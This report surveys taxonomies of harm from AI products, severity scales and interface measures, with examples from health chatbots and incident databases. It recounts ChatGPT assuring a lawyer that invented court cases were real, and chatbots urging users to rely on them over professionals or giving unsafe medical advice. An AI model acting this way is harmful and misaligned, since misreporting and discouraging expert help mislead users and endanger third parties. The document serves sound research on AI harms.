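# Taxonomies of harm from AI products and the interface measures that suit each harm

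## What counts as harm from an AI product, and what an interface can do about it

A harm taxonomy is a set of defined categories for the harms an AI product might cause, such as false information, loss of privacy and bias. The product's builders use these categories to guide their decisions about it. A team that worries about false information may put a link to a source under each answer, and a team that worries about misuse may have the product decline certain questions. Both are interface measures, which are things the user sees or must do that are meant to prevent or reduce a harm. Matching measures to harms is the hard part. For example, a source link can help a reader check a doubtful fact, but it does nothing for someone whose diagnosis has leaked.

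An assistant that answers health questions for the public presents most of the difficulties. Anyone can type in a symptom, the assistant keeps some of what users tell it for later conversations, and no doctor reads the answers before they go out. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is a product of this general kind. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) says that about a third of American adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026.

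### Harm, risk and severity

A harm is an outcome that damages people or their interests. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains the definitions this intergovernmental body has proposed for AI incidents. It lists four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights (including labour and intellectual property rights), and damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI incident" is an event that leads to one of these harms, and an "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to one. If the health assistant tells a user to take a dangerous dose, that is a hazard even if she notices the mistake and doesn't take the pills, and it becomes an incident if she takes them and falls ill.

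Risk combines how likely a harm is with its severity, which is how bad the harm would be if it happened. The OECD and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks and countermeasures for general-purpose AI, both define risk this way. Severity can differ from one group of people to another, so *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method of risk assessment, gives each affected group its own severity value.

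In real conversations, knowing more about the user raises the estimated likelihood of harm more than its estimated severity. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines 15,555 health conversations from the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 7 on how likely harm was and, separately, on how severe it would be. For 5,657 of the conversations, the scoring was repeated with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats, such as an ulcer or an operation. Likelihood scores rose by 0.55 to 0.73 points on average, depending on the country, while severity scores rose by only 0.32 to 0.39. The severity of a possible harm can mostly be judged from the text, but its likelihood depends on the reader. For example, a plan for lifting heavy weights is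 harmless to most readers but dangerous to someone who has just had surgery. About one in four of the conversations that had looked acceptable fell into the high-risk band once the scoring model had the profile.

### From a wrong sentence to a wrong dose

DeVerna and colleagues retell the case of a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, and they never recovered the answer he had read.

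The harm in this case is the poisoning. The chatbot's answer, if it did recommend bromide as food, was a defect in the output. The man then believed the answer, obtained the chemical and ate it. Without the transcript, nobody can say how much of the mistake was in the text and how much was in his reading of it. Interface measures mostly act after the output and before the harm. A source link, for example, gives the reader a chance to catch a false statement before acting on it, though it doesn't correct the statement.

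People can also reach bad outcomes with a model that gives good answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had a chatbot to help, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or what they already knew. When given the whole scenario directly, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group.

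In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words got opposite advice; one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

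Nobody in the experiment was ill, so it measured decisions rather than injuries, and the models it used (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. But better models alone may not fix the problem. In the conversations Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, the share of high-risk answers rose in all four countries with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell in only two with GPT-5.2. They could not isolate the reason, but one possibility is that newer models refuse less and answer more.

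An AI product can harm a third party, meaning someone who isn't using it. In one of the donated conversations, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. A warning on the screen protects the infant only if the adult reads it and acts on it.

### Where a product can respond

Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* advises companies that build on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service to plan for four layers. At the model layer, developers train the model towards some behaviour and away from other behaviour. The safety system is a set of filters around the model that block harmful content. The application layer contains the interface and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. The fourth layer, which Microsoft calls positioning, consists of documentation,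 guidelines and usage rules that tell people what the product can and cannot do.

Suppose a pregnant woman asks the health assistant how much of a prescription drug she can take. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar real case, in which ChatGPT gave a pregnant user specific dosages without advising her to consult anyone. Training could make the model more likely to send her to a doctor. A filter could detect questions about drugs in pregnancy and substitute a prepared reply. The system prompt could forbid the model from giving doses to pregnant users. The interface could put a pharmacist's phone number above the answer, or withhold the answer until she confirms that she has spoken to someone. The usage rules could rule out using the product for dosing decisions, but she will probably never open them.

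The user sees the interface every time she uses the product, but sees the usage rules only if she looks for them. She sees only the effects of the training, filters and system prompt. Refusals are harder to classify. The model or a filter decides to refuse, but the user sees a message on her screen, so a refusal counts as an interface measure too. Designers can choose how the message is worded and whether it still offers the safe part of what she asked for, whichever one made the decision.

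Some teams control only some of the layers. Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps*, a guide to running applications built on large language models, describes the model and the filters as typically part of the platform, which gives many applications the same built-in protections. A small firm that builds a health assistant on someone else's model therefore has the most control over the prompt and the interface, whether or not those are the best places to fix the problem.

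### Six ways an interface can push

Designers use "affordance" for the way an object's features make an action possible or suggest it. A button, for example, affords clicking. The sociologist Jenny Davis thought this left out how strongly a design pushes users. Writing on The Society Pages, a sociology site, she recalled a student's question about the difference between a wooden fence and a perimeter rope. Both keep people off a property, but the fence works like an order to stay out and the rope like a polite request. Her first typology had four verbs, and *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) expanded it to six: request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. The verbs are metaphors, because any request comes from the object's maker.

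Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, took the six verbs over for AI products and ranked them by force. Applied to the health assistant, they might look like this:

| Verb | Force | Example on the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Strongest push towards an action | The chat stays closed until the user confirms that this is not an emergency |
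| Encourage | Moderate push | A large button beside an answer about chest pain dials the emergency number |
| Request | Mild suggestion | A line under the answer asks the user to check it against the leaflet in the packet |
| Allow | Neutral | A settings page lets the user delete saved facts about their health |
| Discourage | Moderate dissuasion | A short delay and a second tap stand between the user and copying out a medication schedule |
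| Refuse | Strongest opposition | The assistant withholds the dose of a prescription drug, and no setting releases it |

The delay before copying is an example of friction, a deliberate extra step or pause that makes the user think before accepting or acting on an output. The withheld dose is a hard block, which the user cannot override.

Putting the verbs on one scale loses a distinction from Davis's early version, in which requests and demands come from the object, while allowing and encouraging are responses to something the user already wants to do. Ibrahim and colleagues simply rank "encourage" above "request". A single scale makes it easier to decide how strongly an interface should push, but an unprompted reminder may well feel different to users from help with something they already want to do, even at the same strength.

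A verb also means little without a user action attached. Ibrahim and colleagues write an affordance as *A(d)*, where *d* is a design feature and *A(d)* pairs a degree of force with a user action. One feature can have several affordances. For example, the delay before copying discourages copying and may encourage reading. Some features can increase the risk of harm. In a case study of people who seek medical advice from chatbots, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that typing indicators and human-looking profile pictures encourage users to disclose sensitive facts, and that a poorly visible notice about AI use discourages them from checking what they read. They offer these as hypotheses to test, drawn from a wider review of harmful designs.

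The effect of an interface measure also depends on who is using it. In an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Davis named three conditions that change how a design affects a person: what they know about its functions, their skill in operating it, and how far their culture and institutions support them in using it. A request in English to check the leaflet doesn't help someone who can't read English, and advice to see a doctor is hard to follow where the nearest one is a day's travel away.

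### One assistant, four kinds of trouble

Most of what can go wrong with an AI product could go wrong when it answers the pregnant woman's question. It may give her a false dose. A hallucination is false or invented content that a model presents as fact, and DeVerna and colleagues point out that fluent, confident prose gives users no sign of an error. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, a language model rated about one in five health conversations as high-risk, although the most common score was the safest one on the scale. One of the researchers closely read 128 high-risk conversations and found that 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice, such as approval of a dangerously low-calorie diet as "balanced", and 56 lacked a needed referral to a professional or played down the urgency. These are ratings of risk, and the researchers did not follow up what happened to the users.

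Her answer may also depend on who she seems to be. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that chatbots inferred users' ethnicity from their writing alone and applied different standards when recommending medical help. By contrast, Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes a study of 960 ChatGPT Health responses that found no significant effect of race or gender, though the product underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. But the study's test cases came from clinicians and could easily miss a bias triggered by a user's own phrasing. The woman cannot detect such a bias because she sees only her own answer. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product designers, notes that bias may emerge only in patterns across many users.

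To get a useful reply, she has told the assistant that she is pregnant, and it may keep that information. Privacy leakage is personal information reaching people or uses that the person did not expect or agree to. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found personal health data in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations from the same pool of donated histories. That is nearly three times the 7.7% that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classed as health conversations. Zaman and Hoque used a broader definition, which included diet, sleep habits and age given as context for a medical question, but presumably people also mention their health while asking about something else. They also searched the message before each entry in ChatGPT's saved memory for phrases such as "remember this", in several languages, and found no such request for more than 95% of the entries. Even a correct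 answer about the drug can leave the same record behind.

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong or incomplete, as when the user takes a wrong dose because the AI suggested it. Microsoft calls it "a design-level harm as much as a model-level one", since a disclaimer that is easy to miss or a screen that looks authoritative can cause it. The output can also encourage it. In 16 of the 128 high-risk conversations, ChatGPT encouraged the user to rely on it over professional help, and one of Bean and colleagues' participants justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Strictly speaking, overreliance is a behavior that leads to harm, whereas leaking a user's pregnancy harms her directly. Microsoft still lists both inaccurate output and overreliance as harms, which may help design teams because the two call for different changes to the screen.

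## How writers divide AI product harms into categories

Microsoft mostly groups harms by what is wrong with the output, and its list has separate entries for inaccurate output and overreliance. Other writers group harms by what they damage, by broad area of risk, or by cause. The choice affects which problems a team notices and where it looks for a fix.

### Sorting by the defect

Microsoft's guide for designers has six categories. Output is inaccurate if it is wrong or made up, incomplete if it leaves out something the user needs, biased if it reflects unfair assumptions about a group, and inappropriate or unsafe if it is offensive or could help someone do harm. The other two concern the product around the output. Non-transparency means users don't know they are dealing with AI, or can't tell where an answer came from. Overreliance means users accept the answer without reviewing it.

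Someone looking at the screen can apply most of this list. Microsoft suggests that feedback forms offer choices such as "Output wasn't factual" and "No sources provided", and a user can pick one without knowing why the model went wrong or what harm the error might cause. But the list doesn't separate trivial defects from serious ones, so a wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose for a pregnant woman both count as inaccurate output.

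### Sorting by the damage

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, classifies harms by the type of damage. *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, plus effects on individual autonomy, meaning people's freedom to make their own decisions. For each type, the company considers factors such as how likely the effect is, whom it falls on, how long it lasts and how much the technology contributes to it. When Anthropic gave its models the ability to operate a computer, it used the scheme to consider the risks of the software they might use. For example, banking software could enable automated fraud, and communication tools could enable phishing.

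Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, go into more detail. More than 25 volunteers, among them journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, worked from over 1,500 incidents and issues in a public collection called the AIAAIC Repository. Their taxonomy has nine types of harm:

- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
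- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

These are divided into 69 specific harms, such as bodily injury and defamation. An annotator can assign as many harms to an incident as seem to apply, and marks each as actual or potential. The group left out causes partly so that the categories would still work when the technology changed.

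The AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. It then divides both into tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which they can't observe directly or which has no material effect. Tangible harm is easier to detect, so the data on it are more consistent. CSET leaves the finer categories to whoever uses the framework.

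Schemes like these help a team decide what matters most and whom to protect. They are less useful for finding the fault, because a category like "physical harm" includes both patients who followed a wrong answer and patients who misread a correct one.

### Sorting by domain and by cause

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted risks into six broad areas: misinformation; malicious use; toxic output and the way AI represents people; information and safety; damage to people's autonomy and integrity; and harm to society, the economy or the environment. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues count this taxonomy among the most widely used.

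Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built a larger scheme from it in *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT. They collected 1,612 risks from 65 existing taxonomies, tried to place each risk in the classification that fitted best, and changed the categories wherever a risk didn't fit. The result has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These contain 24 subdomains, and overreliance falls under human-computer interaction.

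The seven domains are sorted by different principles. Misinformation is a defect in the output, malicious actors are a cause, and environmental harm is a type of damage. This mix is untidy, but it makes the scheme a good checklist. The taxonomies that Slattery and colleagues collected covered eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and none covered them all, so a team that borrows a single published list will probably miss something.

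Slattery and colleagues couldn't fit causes into the same scheme, because a broad cause such as humans creating dangerous AI by mistake is hard to place beside a narrow one such as noisy training data. They therefore built a second taxonomy that classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each. The risks in their collection split almost evenly between AI (41%) and human causes (39%), and between intentional (34%) and unintentional ones (35%), while 62% arose after deployment. Intent is probably the most useful of these labels for interface design, because a warning may help a user who is making a mistake but will do little about one who means harm.

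### One incident under four schemes

In 2023 a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a case for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury. The resulting brief cited at least six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When Schwartz asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The court found that the cases did not exist and fined the lawyers.

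The case is now the AI Incident Database's *Incident 541*, an entry in a public collection of reported AI failures. Under four of the schemes, it might look like this:

| Scheme | Label | What a team would probably fix |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, by defect | Inaccurate output, and overreliance | The answer and the screen around it, so that an invented case doesn't look like a real one |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, by damage | Loss of the right to due process, with financial and reputational loss | The last step before the brief leaves the product, because the court and the other side never see the chat |
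| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Misinformation | The accuracy of the model's factual answers in general |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The released model, with no effort spent on catching bad actors |

The labels in the last two rows come from the database, which used software to assign them. The labels in the first two rows follow from the definitions. Microsoft gives "hallucinated citations" as an example of inaccurate output, and Abercrombie and colleagues define due process as fair and effective treatment by the justice system. In the OECD's incident monitor, *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025) similarly treats an invented citation in another filing as a violation of rights, because it could lead to an unjust outcome.

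Some of these labels are debatable. ChatGPT invented the cases, but Schwartz filed them without looking them up, so a coder could reasonably have named a human as the cause. The subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use" fits at least as well as "false or misleading information". A team that saw only the database's labels might improve the model without helping lawyers check its output.

Coders can also disagree about who suffered. The database names Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their client, Mata, as the people harmed. Mata is a third party because he did not use ChatGPT himself. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Linda Kevins, a New York judge who ruled on a later filing, gave a longer list. She said such mistakes waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, and may damage the reputations of judges whose names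 appear on fake opinions.

### Who gets hurt: 499 incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) recorded each harm separately from the failure that caused it. They gathered 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software collects its entries and it defines an incident more broadly.

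For each incident, Li and colleagues noted the type of output (text, image, video, audio or a mixture), up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Two researchers practised together on a random tenth of the incidents. They coded the rest separately and met from time to time to settle all disagreements.

Where a report didn't make clear whether anyone had come to harm, the coders assumed that someone had. For example, one chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, and they coded the case as if that decision had been wrong. Where an incident involved more than two types of harm, they recorded only the two most severe. The totals may therefore include harms that never happened, and they leave out some of the less severe ones.

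Li and colleagues found 41 harms, which they grouped into 12 categories. The largest category was autonomy, with 178 cases, almost all of them impersonation or identity theft (108) or the loss of copyright or of control over one's own likeness (69). Political and economic harm came next with 106, nearly all of it political manipulation, followed by misinformation with 84. Privacy and security had 47 cases, and physical harm had nine, five of which were deaths. One harm, which they call "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier taxonomies. Their example is magazines that stopped taking online submissions after a flood of AI-written stories.

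Li and colleagues also identified 14 failure modes, or ways a system, its makers or its users cause harm. They sorted these by the stage at which each arises. An incident can fall under several failure modes.

| Stage | Total | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to meet the norms of the context (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safety guardrails (13), failure of common sense (2) |
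| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of openness about what the model can do (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

Most of the incidents harmed third parties. Individuals who weren't using the system, such as the subject of a deepfake, were harmed most often. All but one of the autonomy harms fell on people or organisations other than the user, and all but one of the political and economic harms fell on society at large. Malicious use and undisclosed or unwelcome use were the most frequent failures behind third-party harm. Hallucination was the failure most often tied to harm to people who interacted with the system, including both users and developers in Li and colleagues' classification.

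This difference matters for interface design because many interface measures depend on the user's cooperation. A lawyer about to cite an invented case wants to get it right, so a source link or a reminder helps him. Someone making a deepfake to defraud a company will click through any warning. Protecting third parties from deliberate misuse therefore requires measures that work against the user's wishes or outside the interface.

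An earlier study of 639 incidents found the opposite, that most harmed the person directly using the system. That study covered AI of all types, and Li and colleagues think generative AI causes a different pattern of harm. They point to research on speech generators that also found mostly third-party victims. But the earlier study used language models to classify its incidents, whereas Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand, so the difference in method may explain some of the gap.

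The overall totals can also mislead a team building one type of product. Text systems account for 219 of the 499 incidents, and hallucination was prominent among their failures. Malicious use ranked first for every other type of output. The builders of a text-based health assistant should therefore worry about hallucination more than its share of the whole dataset suggests.

### Why overreliance hardly appears

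Li and colleagues coded "over-reliance" as a harm in only one of 499 incidents. But Microsoft considers it so important that a product scoring 0 or 1 for preventing it fails the company's review, however well it does on everything else.

Much of the gap comes from the definition of over-reliance. Li and colleagues based their list of harms partly on that of Abercrombie and colleagues, who class over-reliance as a psychological harm and define it as an "unfettered and/or obsessive belief" in the qualities of a system that leads to problems such as addiction, anxiety or a lack of critical thinking. Schwartz trusted ChatGPT too much, but nothing suggests he was obsessed with it.

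His type of mistake does appear in the dataset, as a failure mode called "improper use." It covers people who use AI for work that requires professional training or has to meet industry standards, and who don't review the output properly. Li and colleagues found 23 cases. When false information from an AI reached a court, they coded both hallucination and improper use, and they considered both necessary for the harm. The 23 cases leave out much of what product teams mean by overreliance, such as someone at home believing a bad answer about a headache, because that isn't professional work.

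The coding rules also make misplaced trust easy to leave out, because they allow only two harms. A coder who has recorded a lost case and a ruined reputation can't add the misplaced trust that led to them. And when a person accepts small errors every day, there may never be an event that anyone would report.

Other collections have equally low counts. Rao and colleagues compared risks listed by researchers, risks that developers mention in their model documentation, and harms recorded in the AI Incident Database. Overreliance and loss of human agency together made up 7% of the researchers' risks, 0.6% of the developers' risks and 2% of the recorded harms. On the AI Incident Database's page for the MIT taxonomy, the five largest domains account for 948 of 988 classified incidents. The two remaining domains, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harm, account for the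 other 40.

These numbers are weak evidence that overreliance is rare, because people who record outcomes will tend to write down the harm that overreliance led to instead. Designers still have a good reason to keep overreliance on their lists, since they can do something about it.

### What incident databases miss

Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and the AIAAIC Repository also specifies that it is sudden. The databases therefore probably miss harms that build up slowly. Li and colleagues mention the loss of critical thinking, psychological addiction to chatbots and isolation from other people, and suspect that such harms fall mostly on users. If so, third parties may bear a smaller share of all harm than their share of reported incidents suggests.

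*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 reported incidents involving children, found a similar bias. Reports favoured acute events that suit a lawsuit or a news story over harms that are "slow-accumulating, private, or normalized", such as a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot, which has no incident date.

People are also more likely to report what they find striking and less likely to report what they would like to hide. Li and colleagues expect the databases to contain too many deepfakes and too few failures of design or testing, which companies have little reason to publicize. Students and employees who use AI against the rules will usually keep quiet too. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2%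 of the incidents.

The number of recorded cases of a harm depends heavily on who is looking for it, as invented citations show. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about hallucinated content. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the software vendor Vaquill found 2,184 on it in October 2026. Li and colleagues' dataset, which is older and draws on general databases, has 13 cases of "erosion of due process". Courts are unusually good at exposing invented citations because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check them, and judges may then describe the problem in public rulings. Nobody does the same when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice at home, so the length of Charlotin's list doesn't show that lawyers are more gullible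 than patients.

Incident counts are useful for learning what can go wrong and how, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. A team that set its priorities by them alone would devote very few resources to overreliance.

### Overlap and disagreement

Even with perfect reporting, some harms would fit more than one category. Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the risks in the MIT collection into the seven domains, and its choices matched those of the human coders 83% of the time. They found that many of the mismatches were defensible. For example, one entry says that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leakage. The model filed it under misinformation and the humans filed it under discrimination and toxicity, but it belongs under both.

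The choice of taxonomy can also change how common a type of harm appears. When Rao and colleagues classified the risks in developers' documentation, 44% came under discrimination and toxicity in the MIT taxonomy, and more than 62% came under the nearest equivalent in the DeepMind taxonomy. The DeepMind taxonomy has no category for plain technical failure, so some risks of that kind ended up under its equivalent of discrimination and toxicity.

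People also disagree about which category an example belongs in, even when it was written to be clear. For a survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios, each meant to illustrate one failure mode. After eight experts reviewed the scenarios, the researchers moved two to a different failure mode and noted other plausible failure modes for four more. The 960 members of the public who then took the survey knew about failures they could see in an output, such as hallucination, but were often unaware of earlier failures, such as those in how developers collect data. User reports will probably have the same gap.

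Abercrombie and colleagues used disagreement between annotators to improve their definitions. Over nine rounds in early 2024, they made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident. Alpha measures agreement between annotators, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Where alpha was low, they looked for the definition that had caused the disagreement. They don't expect the average alpha ever to reach 1. At the time of writing, nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy.

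Agreement may also vary with what is being labeled. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label incidents independently and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but 0.76 to 0.83 for who or what had suffered the harm. Both models came from Anthropic and might make some of the same mistakes, although the main one also agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. If the victim is harder to identify than the type of risk, a dataset's split between users and third parties is less certain than its split by risk type.

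Abercrombie and colleagues concede that classifying harms can itself do damage. A simple label can hide how bad a harm was, or make it look ordinary by grouping it with milder ones, and a team can put a lot of work into sorting harms without preventing any. They reply that people need common words before they can compare harms, as engineers in aerospace and healthcare learned long ago. For example, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository define harms differently, which makes their records inconsistent. Slattery and colleagues found the same problem among researchers, who use words like "privacy" in different senses.

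Allmendinger and colleagues' study supports this reply. They labelled both the incidents and the companies' filings with the MIT subdomains, so they could check whether a company had told investors about a type of harm before it happened. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next regular filing. The share fell when they used coarser categories, to 42% with the seven broad domains and to 26% when a mention of any AI harm counted as a match. The categories are imperfect, but the researchers could not have made this comparison without a common set.

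## How the severity of a harm is judged

A team that can't fix every harm has to judge which ones are worst, and a harm's category doesn't show how bad it is. Most published methods break the judgment into factors and score each one.

### What makes one harm worse than another

Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies judge severity by scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is how serious the harm is for each person, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is how hard it would be to restore them to the position they were in before. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* describes assessments based on these principles. If the health assistant reveals a user's pregnancy to her employer, the scope is one person, but the harm can't be fully undone because nobody can make the employer forget. A company that can't address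 every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become permanent if it delayed.

Anthropic lists seven factors: likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution and the feasibility of mitigation. It mentions children, marginalized communities and people in crisis as groups that may face greater risk. Strictly speaking, only scale, affected populations and duration concern severity. Risk combines severity with likelihood, causality and the technology's contribution concern how far the product is responsible, and feasibility concerns whether the harm can be reduced. All of these matter to a decision, but a team that mixes them together may rate a harm as mild because it is hard to prevent.

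Anthropic's list doesn't include reversibility. Duration is the closest factor, but a data leak may last a minute and be impossible to undo, while a rash from the wrong cream may last for weeks and heal completely. Vulnerability can make a harm more severe as well as more likely, since a drug that gives most adults a headache may damage a fetus.

Some methods also score how easy a fault is to detect. This isn't part of severity either, but it affects priorities because a fault that nobody notices keeps doing damage. Users spot a garbled sentence at once but may miss a wrong dose, because it looks much like a right one.

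### Anchored scales

People asked to score severity from 1 to 5 without further guidance will each have a different idea of what a 3 means. An anchored scale attaches a description or example to each level, as some content filters do for violent or hateful text. *Particip-AI* (2024), a survey of the public about future uses of AI, used jaywalking, theft, arson and terrorism as anchors for harm. These are easy to understand, but it isn't obvious whether leaking a diagnosis is closer in severity to theft or to arson.

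An older scale in the AI Incident Database covers every type of harm, so a rating alone reveals little about what happened. "Severe" can mean that a small number of people died or suffered grave injuries, or that an incident significantly disrupted financial or political interests across a region. Near misses also count the same as actual harm.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) rates each type of harm separately. It takes ten categories from the CSET framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which left severity levels to a future version. Mylius's tool has a language model summarize the reports of an incident and list the harms. In a second request, the model rates the harms from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. Mylius doesn't claim that a given severity level is equally bad in every category.

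The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses an expanded version of this scale. It has 13 categories, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic, and a language model still does the rating. The three new categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a large number of negligible ratings doesn't mean that a type of harm is usually mild.

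In early spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. These gaps were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. Humans don't agree well with each other either. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on the original ten categories. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large differences more heavily than small ones, was 0.31, which is usually labelled "fair".

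The two reviewers then settled their differences, and several language models matched this consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. However, the reviewers had not agreed closely, and the sample is tiny. The comparison probably also makes the models look better than they are, because an answer two people have discussed is likely to be less erratic than either person's first attempt. Still, the result suggests that the main problem is the difficulty of the judgment, not the use of a machine to make it.

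### What 272 experts thought most severe

The largest attempt to rank AI risks on an anchored scale is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

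MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, has published the definitions of the levels for ten types of harm. Three of them are as follows:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
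| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

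Where a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that applied.

If organizations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, the experts expected the most severe harm to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. The average scores for these five ranged only from 3.49 down to 3.44, so their exact order means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. When they assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and five risks stayed above 10%.

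These probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often expect extreme outcomes more than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They also didn't ask participants which countermeasures would work, so a designer can't use the results to decide whether a source link is worth adding.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the scale's anchors for different harms may not be equivalent. Their example is permanent authoritarian rule, which shares a level with more than a million deaths but might belong with more than 100 million. The financial column also has no level for a $50 billion loss, because the researchers raised the threshold for "catastrophic" to $100 billion after early testers pointed out that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

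The lower levels are a bigger problem for a product team, because almost any harm that a health assistant does to one user would fall into the bottom three. The man who poisoned himself with bromide was hospitalized with hallucinations, but his injuries count as "minor" on this scale because he survived. That makes sense when the top level is the end of humanity. A team can borrow the method, but it needs its own anchors to separate a headache from a hospital stay.

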